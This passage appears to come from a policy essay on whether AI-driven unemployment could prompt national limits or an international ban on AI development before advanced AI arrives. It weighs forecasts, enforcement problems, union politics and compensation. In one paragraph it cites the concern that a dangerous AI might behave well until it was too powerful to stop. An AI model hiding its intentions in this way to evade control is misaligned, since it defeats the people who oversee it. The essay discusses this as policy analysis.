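If the job losses started eight months later, the limit could be delayed by two years. With losses beginning in December 2027, unemployment would be only 6.75% at the November 2028 election, and the winners might not have promised anything. If Congress then waited for the 2030 elections and needed the same time afterwards, the limit would take effect in December 2032.

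The fastest plausible version relies on a presidential order. If Trump issued one in January 2028, when unemployment in the example is 6.25%, and it took effect a month later, the lag would be ten months. Leicht suggests this could happen because Trump's coalition combines economic populists, whose voters care about keeping their jobs, with technology executives who strongly oppose slowing AI. The two groups clashed in December 2024 over visas for skilled foreign workers, and the executives mostly prevailed. Job losses would strain the coalition much more, but that dispute is a reason not to count on an early order.

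AI would keep improving during the lag. McGuire cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, they would double 11 times in 44 months, a roughly 2,000-fold increase. That number is hard to interpret, because a model with twice the measured capability can't do twice as many jobs. Still, a law drafted for the AI of 2029 might be a poor fit for the AI of December 2030.

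### How the answer depends on the forecast

In the AI Futures Project's November update, Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

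On this forecast, politics would react too late. The limit in the worked example would take effect about three years after the superhuman researcher arrived, and even the presidential order would come after the arrival. The forecast is uncertain, since recent progress surprised the group that made it. In August, the group's most aggressive model gave a chance of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group now infers a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's estimate. Because the model underestimated progress, its error gives little reason to expect more time.

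Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). A limit that took effect in December 2030 would come about nine years before that. If it halved the pace of progress, full automation due at the start of 2040 would slip to about 2049. Politics would have reacted in time to make a large difference.

Patel's own forecast of superintelligence by 2030, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), falls between the two. A presidential order in early 2028 might come before then, but a law passed on the example's timetable probably would not.

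The 2027 and 2040 forecasts are for different milestones, and AI might replace AI researchers long before it replaces every other worker. Forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. In a "software-only singularity", AI systems find more efficient ways to use existing chips and data, which leads to still better systems, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%. Even Erdil's estimate leaves a real possibility that the decisive advances will come before political limits.

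The pace of AI progress would also affect the size and timing of job losses. If AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, and companies adopted it quickly, unemployment could rise much faster than in the example. The political response might then look more like March 2020 than 1962. If AI improved slowly, workers would have more time to find other jobs, young people would avoid shrinking occupations, and unemployment might never rise by three points. The cases of robots and the automation scare suggest that such losses produce votes or retraining but no national limit, so governments would have more time to act but face less pressure to do so.

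### If laboratories automate their own research first

AI companies could automate their own research while most other workers kept their jobs. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers and engineers, too few to affect national unemployment. A company could also keep its best model for internal use, so voters would not see what it could do.

The evidence so far fits this order better than the reverse. Unemployment was still low in November 2026, but Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was already speeding up its own development considerably by then. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes some jobs in late 2026 and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027. Job losses come first, but by less than a year, which is shorter than any lag for a national law in the worked example.

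Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI* gives a reason to expect the gap to be short. To cause high and lasting unemployment, AI would have to outperform people at a very wide range of jobs, including most of the new ones that displaced workers might move into. An AI that could do this would probably be close to one that could transform science or threaten humanity, and the more dangerous AI might even come first. The argument is weaker for temporary unemployment. AI that replaced only office workers could raise unemployment by several percentage points while they looked for other work, and a few points may be enough to change politics.

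The research group Epoch AI argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI would create more value by doing all the other kinds of work in the economy than by automating research, both before and after it exceeds human performance. It accepts that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. If other work is worth more, companies have a strong reason to sell AI widely as soon as they can, and job losses would come early enough to give some warning.

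However, the most valuable use of AI need not come first. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, while an insurer first has to test the model, connect it to old databases and get legal approval. Research is also worth more to an AI company than its share of economic value suggests, because it helps the company stay ahead of its rivals. AI will probably displace some workers before research is fully automated, but job losses large enough to lead to a national limit could easily come afterwards.

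A late limit would also be harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government could find and monitor, but a finished model can run on a few, and nobody can yet prove that a company has deleted every copy. Restrictions on research depend on tracking a fairly small number of human experts, so they would be much less effective once AI could do the research itself.

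More efficient methods also reduce the number of chips needed for training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years of political delay, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 3,700 at the lowest estimate and only one at the highest. The highest estimate is unlikely to hold for several years. Barnett also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of advanced AI. But even at the lowest estimate, a cap on training would have to get stricter every year to have the same effect.

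### Could labour unrest lead to an international ban?

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper in the journal Philosophy of AI, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that unrest over automation offers the best chance of an international ban on advanced AI research. The ban would be meant to prevent AI from destroying humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had earlier proposed using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a small accident is easy to dismiss as a technical fault, while a very large one may come too late. They add that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

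Mass job losses would be harder to dismiss and would also bring in people who take little interest in AI safety, including unions and small business owners. Labour movements could then press many governments at once to sign and enforce a ban. But the losses have to come quickly. If they are gradual, governments can calm people with small concessions, and displaced workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

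People who want a ban might therefore have to let automation speed up and oppose policies that soften its effects. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this strategy is ethically dubious. It could also bring authoritarian governments to power, or leave skilled people unemployed and angry enough to misuse AI. Sterri and Skjelbred think a limit on deployment alone would also be dangerous, because research would continue and companies would release much more capable systems as soon as the limit ended.

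The historical cases support parts of the argument. Fast, concentrated job losses from Chinese imports led to broad tariffs, while slower losses from robots did not lead to limits on them. Small firms benefited from the German ban on cigar machines, so it is plausible that some employers would back restrictions on AI.

The cases give much less support to the idea of an international research ban. None of them involved workers in several countries winning a common limit, or a government stopping the development of better machines. Job losses often moved voters towards nationalist parties, which are unlikely to support a treaty that would require foreign inspectors in data centres. Sterri and Skjelbred mention the risk of an authoritarian backlash, but the evidence suggests that nationalism is closer to the usual result of job losses than to a side effect.

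American unions have started to oppose AI more openly. Wilkins's *Injury to One* reports that leaders of several large unions appeared at a conference in April 2026 with Bernie Sanders, who renewed a call to pause AI development until there were adequate safety nets. That is some evidence for a labour-led campaign against AI development. But according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), the head of the AFL-CIO asked for guardrails and protections, the head of the car workers' union wanted a fair share of the profits, and the Teamsters' president wanted a safety driver in every robotaxi. Employers and governments could meet all these demands without stopping research.

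Unions and safety advocates have worked together before. Leicht notes that SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Such an alliance can help win a majority in a state legislature, but an international ban would require much more.

Sterri and Skjelbred also consider the objection that the unrest would come too late. They reply that advanced models need enormous investments, and investors will stop paying unless companies can sell products. They therefore expect widespread automation to come before AI that threatens humanity. Their argument is reasonable if the dangerous models are many years and several rounds of investment away. It is much weaker if those models are only a year away, because companies have already raised much of the money, and investors may value faster research more than current sales.

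### Could compensation end the anger?

Sterri and Skjelbred want to prevent concessions because they expect concessions to work. The clearest historical example is the West Coast dockworkers, who accepted guaranteed pay in 1960 and soon pressed employers to mechanise faster. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that countries already know how to support people who don't work, since at any time most people don't have a job. Unemployment benefits, free education and guaranteed health care can also support displaced workers, and more productive technology makes these programmes easier to afford.

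The government could afford to compensate displaced workers. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 5.1 million extra unemployed people in the worked example would cost about $204 billion a year, less than 1% of American output. Compensation would also arrive sooner than a limit, since Congress can raise benefits within weeks. Many displaced workers could have been receiving money for two years by the time Congress had drafted a limit.

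Politicians and AI companies have begun to discuss more ambitious offers. According to ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition*, Newsom ordered California in May 2026 to study severance standards and "universal basic capital", which would give people a share in the returns from AI. The following month, policymakers in Washington were considering government stakes in AI companies, Garekar (2026) reports in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund and a 32-hour week at full pay, and Anthropic has proposed taxes on computing power and a programme for displaced workers.

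Hall does not think the companies can settle the matter in advance. The New Deal came out of strikes and pressure from radical movements, and people had a part in winning it. An offer from the companies that caused the job losses would look like self-protection, and angry voters would ask for more. Leicht adds that a basic income would leave people dependent on a government that could stop paying once it no longer needed their work.

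These objections apply mainly to a permanent settlement, but a government can delay limits on AI without one. If better benefits win over even a fifth of the people who want to restrict AI, a bill may fall a few votes short in the Senate and have to wait for the next election.

New jobs might reduce the demand for limits more than money would. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries. Support for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply when people considered a case in which AI created jobs as well as eliminating them. Support was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. This is some evidence against Hall's prediction that people will be angriest about losing out in a boom, though judging a hypothetical company is different from losing a job while others get rich. Radical-right voters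 reacted to the job effects as strongly as anyone else. A government that paid displaced claims handlers to work in schools or care homes might therefore weaken the campaign for a limit across the political spectrum, even if AI companies carried on as before.
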